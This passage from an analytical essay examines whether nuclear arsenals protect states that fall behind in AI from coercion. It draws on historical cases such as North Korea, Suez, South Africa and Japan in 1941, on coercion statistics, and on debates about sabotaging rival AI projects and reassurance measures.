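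It is hard to know how much of this resistance depends on nuclear weapons, because North Korea was defying the United States long before it had any. In 1968 it captured an American spy ship, the Pueblo. It held the crew for 11 months, until an American general signed an apology, and it still has the ship. North Korea is also allied with China and has a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul. Its regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, before its first nuclear test. The arsenal probably makes an invasion even less likely, but North Korea might have been able to resist without it.

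Winter-Levy makes a related point about Vietnam and the Taliban, which had no nuclear weapons but both defeated a far more advanced United States. Those wars show that technological superiority doesn't easily become political control. But an arsenal might let a state resist without fighting such a war. Vietnam lost more than a million people, whereas North Korea has defied the United States for decades without another war.

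### Nuclear-armed states that gave way

Britain had nuclear weapons when it invaded Egypt in 1956, but economic pressure from the United States, its closest ally, forced it out. The invasion set off a run on the pound, and the United States refused to support an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain stopped fighting on 6 November, and its last troops left before Christmas. Its arsenal was irrelevant because the United States had not threatened to attack and Britain needed the money.

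This fits Winter-Levy's claim if one accepts that the canal mattered much less to Britain than its own territory or government. Even so, it mattered enough that British leaders had just gone to war over it. The case suggests that a nuclear-armed state can lose a good deal to economic pressure before anything it considers vital is at stake.

South Africa is a harder case for him. It secretly built six nuclear bombs from the late 1970s. In 1985 foreign banks stopped renewing their loans to the country, and the government suspended repayment of much of its debt. Nobody invaded over the unpaid debt, but new foreign lending largely stopped, and the United States and other countries imposed sanctions the following year. President F. W. de Klerk had the bombs dismantled soon after taking office in 1989, released Nelson Mandela in 1990 and lost power in the 1994 election.

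Outside pressure therefore helped to change who governed a nuclear-armed state, although scholars dispute how much. Black South Africans' resistance was probably more important, and the end of the Cold War eased the white government's fear of communism. The arsenal was secret, so it was a weak deterrent, but even an open arsenal would not have renewed the loans or ended the unrest. South Africa traded heavily with the West, and its white voters had a lot to lose from isolation. In both respects, it resembles most rich countries more than North Korea does.

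### What the statistics show

The largest relevant study of how nuclear weapons affect coercion is *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. It covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force.

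Nuclear-armed states succeeded in 20% of their attempts at coercion, and other states in 32%. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference after adjusting for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors. They argue that nuclear weapons are useful for self-defence but seldom for coercion. A bomb can't seize a canal or rescue hostages, and a state making demands rarely has enough at stake to justify using one.

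This helps a state that is behind in AI, because the leader will probably have nuclear weapons too. If the leader can't credibly threaten nuclear use to reverse a nationalisation, its arsenal adds little to the pressure it can apply. But the finding also counts against using nuclear threats to make a supplier restore access to its models, so an arsenal may help a state refuse demands without helping it recover what it has lost.

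In the study's lists of cases, seven of the 51 attempts by nuclear-armed states were against states that also had nuclear weapons. Three of those seven succeeded, compared with only seven of the other 44. Seven cases are far too few to conclude that an arsenal makes a state more likely to yield. But all three successes concerned positions abroad: British troops in Egypt, Soviet missiles in Cuba and a Soviet submarine base there. Nuclear-armed states seem willing to give up distant interests under pressure, as other states do.

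Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied this protection more directly, using all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to turn to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. An arsenal thus seems to limit how far a dispute escalates without keeping a state out of disputes. This roughly fits the argument that arsenals protect a state's ability to refuse, though the study covered crises between states, few of which resemble a dispute over software.

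Other scholars doubt that such comparisons can isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* objected that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Such states might therefore face tougher opponents, which would make their threats look less effective than they are.

Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that a state that expects to lose a confrontation will usually avoid it, so the crises that do occur tend to involve well-matched opponents. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. They expect nuclear strength to affect the outcome mainly when a threat takes the target by surprise.

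If their argument is right, the statistics may understate how much an arsenal protects a state that refuses demands. If governments rarely think of invading a nuclear-armed state over a default, there is no crisis to record. But crises would also be absent if governments had given up such invasions for other reasons, so the data can't settle the question.

Scholars also disagree about whether a larger arsenal helps. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority gives states an advantage in crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann reject this, and object that one database used in such research counts the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although neither had threatened the other. If Kroenig is right, an AI leader that could afford many more weapons might gain leverage even over a state that could still retaliate.

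### Why refusal may get harder

All of this evidence comes from a world in which a poor state could survive without the best technology. The two Koreas had similar incomes until around 1970. The average North Korean now has about one twenty-eighth of the income of the average South Korean, according to NewsTomato, and the UN's food agency estimated that about 45% of North Koreans were undernourished between 2020 and 2022. North Korea's economic system and isolation are to blame for much of this, but the case shows that a state can successfully refuse foreign demands and still fail its people.

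AI could open such a gap much faster. Suppose a closed-off country grows at 3% a year while open countries grow at 30%, starting from equal incomes. The open countries would be 28 times richer after about 14 years. If they grew at 100% a year, as in the faster growth scenarios described earlier, they would reach the same gap in only five years.

Rising incomes at home might keep people content for a while, but not if foreign AI had produced things they badly wanted. A government could probably persuade its citizens to live without better films, but parents would be much less patient if children abroad were being cured of a disease that was killing their own.

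In the earlier example, the state suffered 20 units of harm from doing without and faced another 20 from the remaining risk of war. If the harm from doing without rose to 90, the state would lose 110 by refusing and 100 by giving in. It should then give in, even though its arsenal prevents invasion as well as before. A sanctions study summarised by PoliSciData supports the idea that the harm from doing without matters, as it found two factors reliably associated with success: severe costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions.

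A state might lose less by closing itself off selectively. It could ban foreign AI assistants, which might influence its voters, and still import medicines and machines designed by foreign AI. China already does something like this with the internet and trade. The AI leader could respond by selling the medicines only to countries that admit its assistants, but that would be an open demand, and other suppliers might take the business.

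Closing the country off also requires a government that people obey. Nuclear weapons keep foreign soldiers out, but stopping smuggled phones depends on border guards, who can make money by letting them in. Exporters and banks would lose business from the closure and might back a rival leader who promised to end it. The policy is therefore least reliable for a regime with weak control at home, which may also have the most reason to fear foreign AI.

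Open economies have the most to lose. In July 2015, Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for a financial rescue by 61% to 39%. The European Central Bank had capped its emergency lending to Greek banks, which were closed for three weeks. Eight days after the vote, the government accepted terms at least as harsh. Nuclear weapons would not have helped Greece, because nobody had threatened it with force. A country whose hospitals and payments ran on foreign AI models could be in much the same position.

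North Korea may be a poor guide to such countries for another reason. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that since the late 1970s only insulated, inward-looking regimes have tried to build nuclear weapons, because states that depended on the United States had too much to lose. In 1976, for example, American pressure led South Korea to drop a plan to buy a plutonium plant from France. Most states that have kept their weapons under sanctions were therefore unusually able to withstand sanctions to begin with. Their record is weak evidence of how Britain or France, which built their weapons earlier, would cope.

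### Buying the means to threaten the arsenal

An economic lead could also become a military one. Missile defence has always favoured the attacker, because interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to destroy. AI could reverse this if it automated most of the engineering and brought the interceptor's price down to $100,000.

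A sufficiently rich leader might not need cheaper interceptors. At the original prices, it would have to spend ten times as much as the laggard to buy an interceptor for every new missile. In the earlier example of explosive growth, the leader's economy becomes ten times the size of the laggard's just before year 19. The leader could then afford this if both spent the same share of output.

Missile defense is enormously expensive at present. Winter-Levy mentioned an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles. That is more than 130 times North Korea's annual output, which shows how cheaply a poor country can impose costs on a rich one. But it is only about 0.6% of American output a year, and would be about 0.06% for an economy ten times larger.

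Even with enough money, such a system takes years to build and may not work, because the laggard can use that time to add decoys and more missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a bomb can also arrive by torpedo or in a smuggler's truck. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, nevertheless estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could be ready to disarm a rival in two to five years. If he is right, a surviving arsenal only temporarily protects a state's ability to refuse, and an economic defeat that looks tolerable at first could later become a military one.

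### Does deterrence only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mainly argues that the leading AI state will hesitate to attack a rival as long as it is unsure that it could destroy all of the rival's weapons. The rival can use that time to build more varied and better protected forces, which prolong the uncertainty. This can continue until technological progress slows down, but only if the rival has enough AI to keep up. A state without enough AI can't use this time, and the essay expects it to lose eventually to "advanced technology and industrial attrition".

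The argument depends on how fast AI progress turns into a usable advantage and how fast a threatened state can adapt, as Winter-Levy also observed. But he is more optimistic about states without advanced AI, because many of the best countermeasures are simple. A state can hide its launchers under netting, build dummy ones or drive the real ones faster. Even a country with poor AI could therefore use the time available to protect its weapons. These measures don't help its economy, though, so it might keep a secure arsenal while the economic harm from refusal kept growing.

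The essay argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent even if it "wins" the race to AGI. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it could use its own AI to automate its factories, improve its weapons and counter foreign persuasion. This conclusion seems right for a gap like the present one, which Pimpale puts at about seven months. China also has the world's largest manufacturing sector and already controls what its citizens see online, so closing itself off would hurt it less than almost any other country. The conclusion would be much less certain if the gap grew to several years, for example because export controls kept China short of chips while AI was speeding up AI development.

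Russia fares worse in the essay, which predicts that the Russian economy and conventional forces will become obsolete unless a country such as China supplies chips and models. The predicted obsolescence is plausible. Pimpale similarly expects Russia's armed forces to rely on open models several years behind the best, because they couldn't trust a foreign supplier.

Russia would not necessarily come under anyone's control. The essay calls the influence that nuclear weapons provide "binary and unreliable". That influence would be of little use for shaping events abroad, but a state needs much less influence to refuse demands. Russia produces its own food and energy, so it could survive without American AI more easily than most countries could. The Soviet collapse is weak evidence that being outgrown would bring down Russia's government. The more immediate danger is that Russia would escape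 dependence on the United States by becoming dependent on China. Its arsenal would discourage China from invading, too, but would not stop China from demanding major political concessions in exchange for chips.

According to the essay, the smaller nuclear powers are the easiest to overcome because they have fewer warheads, less varied weapons and, in most cases, less ability to support themselves. The essay warns that they could become vassals purely because their economies were obsolete, and cites China's influence over North Korea through coal and food.

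North Korea is extremely dependent on China, but this has not given China control over its nuclear program, the issue on which the two have disagreed most. China accounts for over 90% of North Korea's recorded trade in most years and voted for UN sanctions after each of its six nuclear tests, but North Korea kept testing. China is reluctant to cut off food or fuel because it fears chaos on its border. A state that led in AI and had no such border to worry about might be more willing to cut off a country that depended on it.

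The other small powers differ too much to be judged together. India has a huge domestic market and grows most of its own food, so it could refuse a lot and would be a valuable customer for any second supplier. Pakistan depends on repeated loans from the International Monetary Fund and would find refusal much more painful. Britain and France have allies, and Pimpale notes that collective defence could force an attacker to deal with several arsenals at once. That would help them against China, but not against the United States, which supplies most of their AI.

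Britain would have particular trouble refusing an American demand. Its submarines carry missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy and maintained at a base in Georgia. If the United States ended that arrangement, the British deterrent would gradually wear out. France builds its own missiles and submarines, so it could refuse without putting its arsenal at risk, but its hospitals and companies would still have to manage without American AI.

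## Whether a surviving arsenal reassures a state that falls behind

A government may feel insecure even if it knows that it can refuse a rival's demands, though not without harm to itself. Its arsenal deters by influencing what the rival believes, but whether the government feels reassured depends on its own beliefs. It may be sure that nobody will attack it and still expect to end up poorer, less important or under different rulers.

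Even if a state's arsenal would survive, the state can't know that in advance. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that expected its submarines to become detectable in five years would feel insecure even if they stayed hidden permanently.

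### What the state wants to keep

An arsenal most reassures a government that mainly wants to keep its territory. In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon points out that a nuclear-armed state's safety from invasion no longer depends on the size of its economy. A government that cared only about its borders could therefore watch a rival's economy grow a hundredfold without much alarm.

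An arsenal is less reassuring to a government that wants to stay in power. Fearon argues that a state can respond to any kind of coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war if enough is at stake, which would include an open demand that its leaders resign. But subversion and persuasion involve no such demand. He admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do if AI could brainwash a country's leaders. He thinks it fanciful that an AI could persuade huge majorities to adopt its owner's view, and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. That may not reassure a one-party state, which has more to fear from division than most states do.

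A nuclear arsenal does almost nothing to help a state keep its wealth, but the state may not need that help. A state that falls behind can keep getting richer, as in the earlier growth example, so its leaders have reason to worry only if they care about the gap itself or expect the rival to exploit it.

States with the most influence abroad have the most to lose by falling behind. Goldstein and Salib conclude that losing the AI race would cost the United States the power to police the globe. The winner might fight proxy wars with impunity as long as it didn't invade a nuclear-armed state. An arsenal may therefore reassure North Korea, whose main aim is to keep its regime in power, more than it would reassure the United States, which has dozens of allies to protect.

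### Options short of sabotage

The simplest response is to accept decline, as the Soviet Union did without a war. A state can also follow closely behind the leader. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy their work and make better use of it. Sabotage would then damage the research China hoped to copy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, writes that Chinese experts reportedly tend to see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model, and see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

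A state that finds this too risky can race harder, but it would have to spend more money and would probably make its AI less safe. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. A government that feared for its survival would presumably be even more tempted to relax its safeguards.

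Stealing the leader's models is a cheaper way to catch up. Brundage cites a finding by RAND experts that the leading companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and Delaney doubts that China could compete while it has fewer chips, even with identical models. If the leader secured its models, the laggard would lose both a way to catch up and a way to see what its rival was doing, which could make sabotage more attractive.

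The laggard can also bargain, perhaps by offering access to its market or minerals or by promising not to interfere with the leader's AI projects. These offers are worth the most while the gap is small, because a leader that is far enough ahead may no longer need anything the laggard has. But that is also when the laggard's government is least likely to think it needs a deal.

### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

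In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Aztecs could not destroy Spanish cities, so we can infer little from the comparison about a state whose arsenal survives.

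Mazarr doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Their intelligence about each other's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and they would have no obvious threshold for attacking. He fears that such a standoff would leave each side watching the other with near-paranoia.

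Delaney restates the argument as three claims, each conditional on the ones before it, and estimates how likely each is to hold:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

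Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney defines near-total disempowerment as either the Communist Party having lost power entirely or China no longer being a great power. The first claim is about what China will expect, so it could be true even if that expectation is wrong.

Delaney's main argument against the first claim is that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. The 70% figure presumably already allows for this, so it should fall if Chinese leaders become confident that their arsenal will survive. How far it should fall depends on which half of the definition one has in mind. If China has a working arsenal, an outside power could hardly remove the Communist Party by invasion and would have to rely on persuasion or unrest. China could lose its great-power status through slow growth alone, but people still call Russia a great power despite its small economy,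 largely because of its arsenal.

If confidence in its arsenal weakened China's motive for sabotage enough to halve the first estimate to 35%, and nothing else changed, the overall figure would fall to about 13%. But a surviving arsenal should raise the other two estimates. It makes severe retaliation against China more dangerous, so China can attempt sabotage more safely. The third claim depends on the risk that a confrontation becomes a catastrophe for the United States, and the arsenal is the main source of that risk. If both of those estimates rose to 70%, the overall figure would be about 17%.

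Stability is most at risk when a state has a working arsenal but expects it to stop working. Its leaders would have a strong motive to act while the arsenal could still deter retaliation. A leading state that wants to avoid sabotage therefore has a reason to leave its rivals' submarines alone and not to boast about what AI will do to them.

### Reasons to wait

Sam Winter-Levy argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that the risk of nuclear war is far more vivid to leaders than the risk of losing an AI race, because states know what a nuclear war would look like but not what life would be like after a rival won, or "whether it really is that bad an outcome".

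On the earlier scale, a nuclear war does a state 1,000 units of harm and losing its autonomy does 100. Suppose its leaders see a 20% chance that a rival's AI lead will end its autonomy, and sabotage would halve that chance. Sabotage would then prevent 10 units of harm on average. A missile strike on datacentres with a 6% risk of nuclear war would add 60 units, which is more than the 50 it would prevent even if the loss of autonomy were otherwise certain. A covert cyberattack with a 0.2% risk would add only 2, so it would be worthwhile.

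Uncertainty about AI is therefore a good reason not to start a war, but a much weaker reason not to spy or hack. Delaney makes a similar distinction, noting that cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, while missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside what states now accept.

Leaders who wait for better evidence may get it late. The Modern War Institute compares AI with the first Soviet atomic test, which American and British weather aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on filter paper. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over. No comparable method exists for detecting superintelligence. The Institute adds that the effects of AI may take years to spread through an economy, which would give a state that has fallen behind longer to respond.

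Uncertainty can also make leaders more fearful. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because states that can't judge a rival's abilities tend to assume the worst. According to a RAND abstract republished as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might strengthen the pressure to act early, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

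Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly. If so, a state that falls behind should worry less about whether to attack and more about whether the leader will attack to stop it from catching up. A surviving arsenal is good protection against such an attack.

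These judgements could change as AI improves. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reads a later RAND paper on the same question as concluding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Explaining the technology's importance to governments might therefore make them more willing to fight over it. Winter-Levy's argument for patience depends on leaders remaining unsure how bad defeat would be, and each impressive new system could reduce that uncertainty.

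### Japan in 1941

Japan is the standard example of a state that preferred war to decline. By July 1941 it had been fighting in China for four years and was buying most of its oil from the United States. When Japan moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July, which effectively cut off trade and oil. The Star-Advertiser reports that Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. Its leaders found this unacceptable, and in December they attacked the United States, whose economy was several times the size of Japan's.

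The political scientist Dale Copeland uses this case in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Snyder's review, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2016), places Copeland's theory between two older ones. Liberals hold that trade promotes peace by making war more expensive, while realists hold that dependence on trade is a weakness that states may try to escape by seizing what they need. Copeland argues that trade promotes peace if leaders expect it to continue. If they expect a rival to cut them off, they may see war as the less bad option. In Law & Liberty's summary, a government may prefer fighting on its own terms to declining until others can coerce it.

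A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF accepts that leaders worry about access to markets but doubts Copeland's research design. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that work like his doesn't explain how leaders' expectations follow from objective conditions. That makes Copeland's theory hard to test, since the clearest sign that leaders were pessimistic may be that they went to war. Monteiro and Debs also observe that large, rapid shifts in economic power are extremely rare. AI might cause one, but there are few historical cases to compare it with. Slower decline often ends peacefully even without nuclear weapons, as when the United States overtook Britain around 1900.

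Nuclear weapons remove one step in Copeland's argument. Economic decline frightens leaders partly because it leads to military weakness, which invites attack. A Japan that could have destroyed American cities would not have needed oil to deter an invasion of its home islands. But its leaders were also trying to keep an empire in China, and their ships would have needed oil even if they had nuclear weapons. They would still have had to give up the empire or find oil elsewhere.

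If Japan and the United States had both had nuclear weapons, Japan would probably not have bombed Pearl Harbor. But it might have been bolder about seizing the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, betting that Americans would not risk their cities for a Dutch colony. Nuclear weapons might therefore have moved the war to a weaker target without preventing it.

The closest modern parallel is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. If China expected to be permanently cut off from them, it might be more tempted to invade, though chip factories are less useful to capture than oil wells. The factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, so they probably could not make chips for long after an invasion. An invasion would still deprive the United States of those chips. China has lived with American restrictions on advanced chips since 2022 without going to war,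 which counts somewhat against a simple version of Copeland's theory. But China can still make less advanced chips and keep using the chips it has, whereas Japan was burning oil it could not replace.

### What else could reassure

Mueller notes that promises of reward have credibility problems, just as threats do. Such promises work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour. This is a problem for a state that falls behind, because the leader may have less reason to keep its word as its lead grows.

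The leader could promise never to cut off a laggard's access to its models or chips. After the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, any government would have reason to doubt such a promise. The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 gives another reason for doubt. Lehmann (2009) argues that American policy helped to create Japan's dependence on American oil, and that the embargo deliberately exploited it. A laggard that accepted generous supplies of AI might wonder whether its rival was also creating a dependence to exploit later.

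Some safety proposals would add to the suspicion. Brundage suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on safety standards, possibly with a way to switch the chips off remotely if the buyer breaks the rules. The leader could use the same switch to enforce a political demand. Handing over a model's weights would be more convincing, but it would also give away part of the lead, and the leader could still withhold the next model.

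**Shared gains.** A leader could give the laggard a fixed share of its output. In the growth example, doubling the laggard's income would take two thirds of the leader's output in year 0, but only 2% just before year 20. By then, however, the leader might have little to fear from the laggard, so the laggard would have to trust the leader's goodwill. A surviving arsenal helps by giving the leader a lasting reason to keep its rival content. But payments would not help a government that mainly wanted to keep its rank, and they would create another form of dependence.

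The United States could promise not to seek regime change, but Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything it could say beforehand that would bind it after it had gained a decisive advantage. One suggestion is to build the promise into American AI models, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a model without this restriction. Delaney expects the United States to be reluctant to restrict itself this much, and China would have trouble checking that it had.

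Such promises have a poor record. In the Algiers Accords of 1981, which ended the hostage crisis in Tehran, the United States pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, politically or militarily. In the mid-1990s Congress reportedly approved about $20 million for covert action against the Iranian government. A nuclear-armed state could at least retaliate if the leading state tried to remove its government by force, but it would have no such remedy if the leading state broke the promise quietly. The two sides might also disagree about what counts as a breach. If a chatbot truthfully answers a Chinese citizen's questions about the Communist Party, an American company would say it is working normally, but Chinese officials might call it subversion.

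The two states could agree to cap their most advanced AI and inspect each other to verify compliance. Brundage thinks this is feasible for the largest systems. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors who knew where the chips were could ask each side to account for how it had used them. The more computing power each side could account for, the less it would have left for a secret project.

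The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic, arguing that civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would need to see closely guarded secrets to tell them apart. They propose instead that leading states and companies make military systems visibly different, for instance by using separate hardware. This might calm fears of a surprise attack, but it would do little to reassure a state that fears economic or political dominance, because the AI it fears is civilian.

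A cap also preserves whatever gap exists when it starts, so the state that is behind may expect it to make that gap permanent. The two sides might still agree to a cap if both feared something else more than they feared each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games, in which adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

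The leader could also deliberately leave its datacentres open to attack, an option Mueller attributes to Hendrycks and colleagues. The laggard could then respond to an abuse of power by damaging the AI behind it, which is a more credible threat than destroying cities. But Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies, so making it vulnerable enough would be physically and politically difficult. The leader would also have to keep its datacentres exposed after its lead became decisive, when it would have the least reason to do so.
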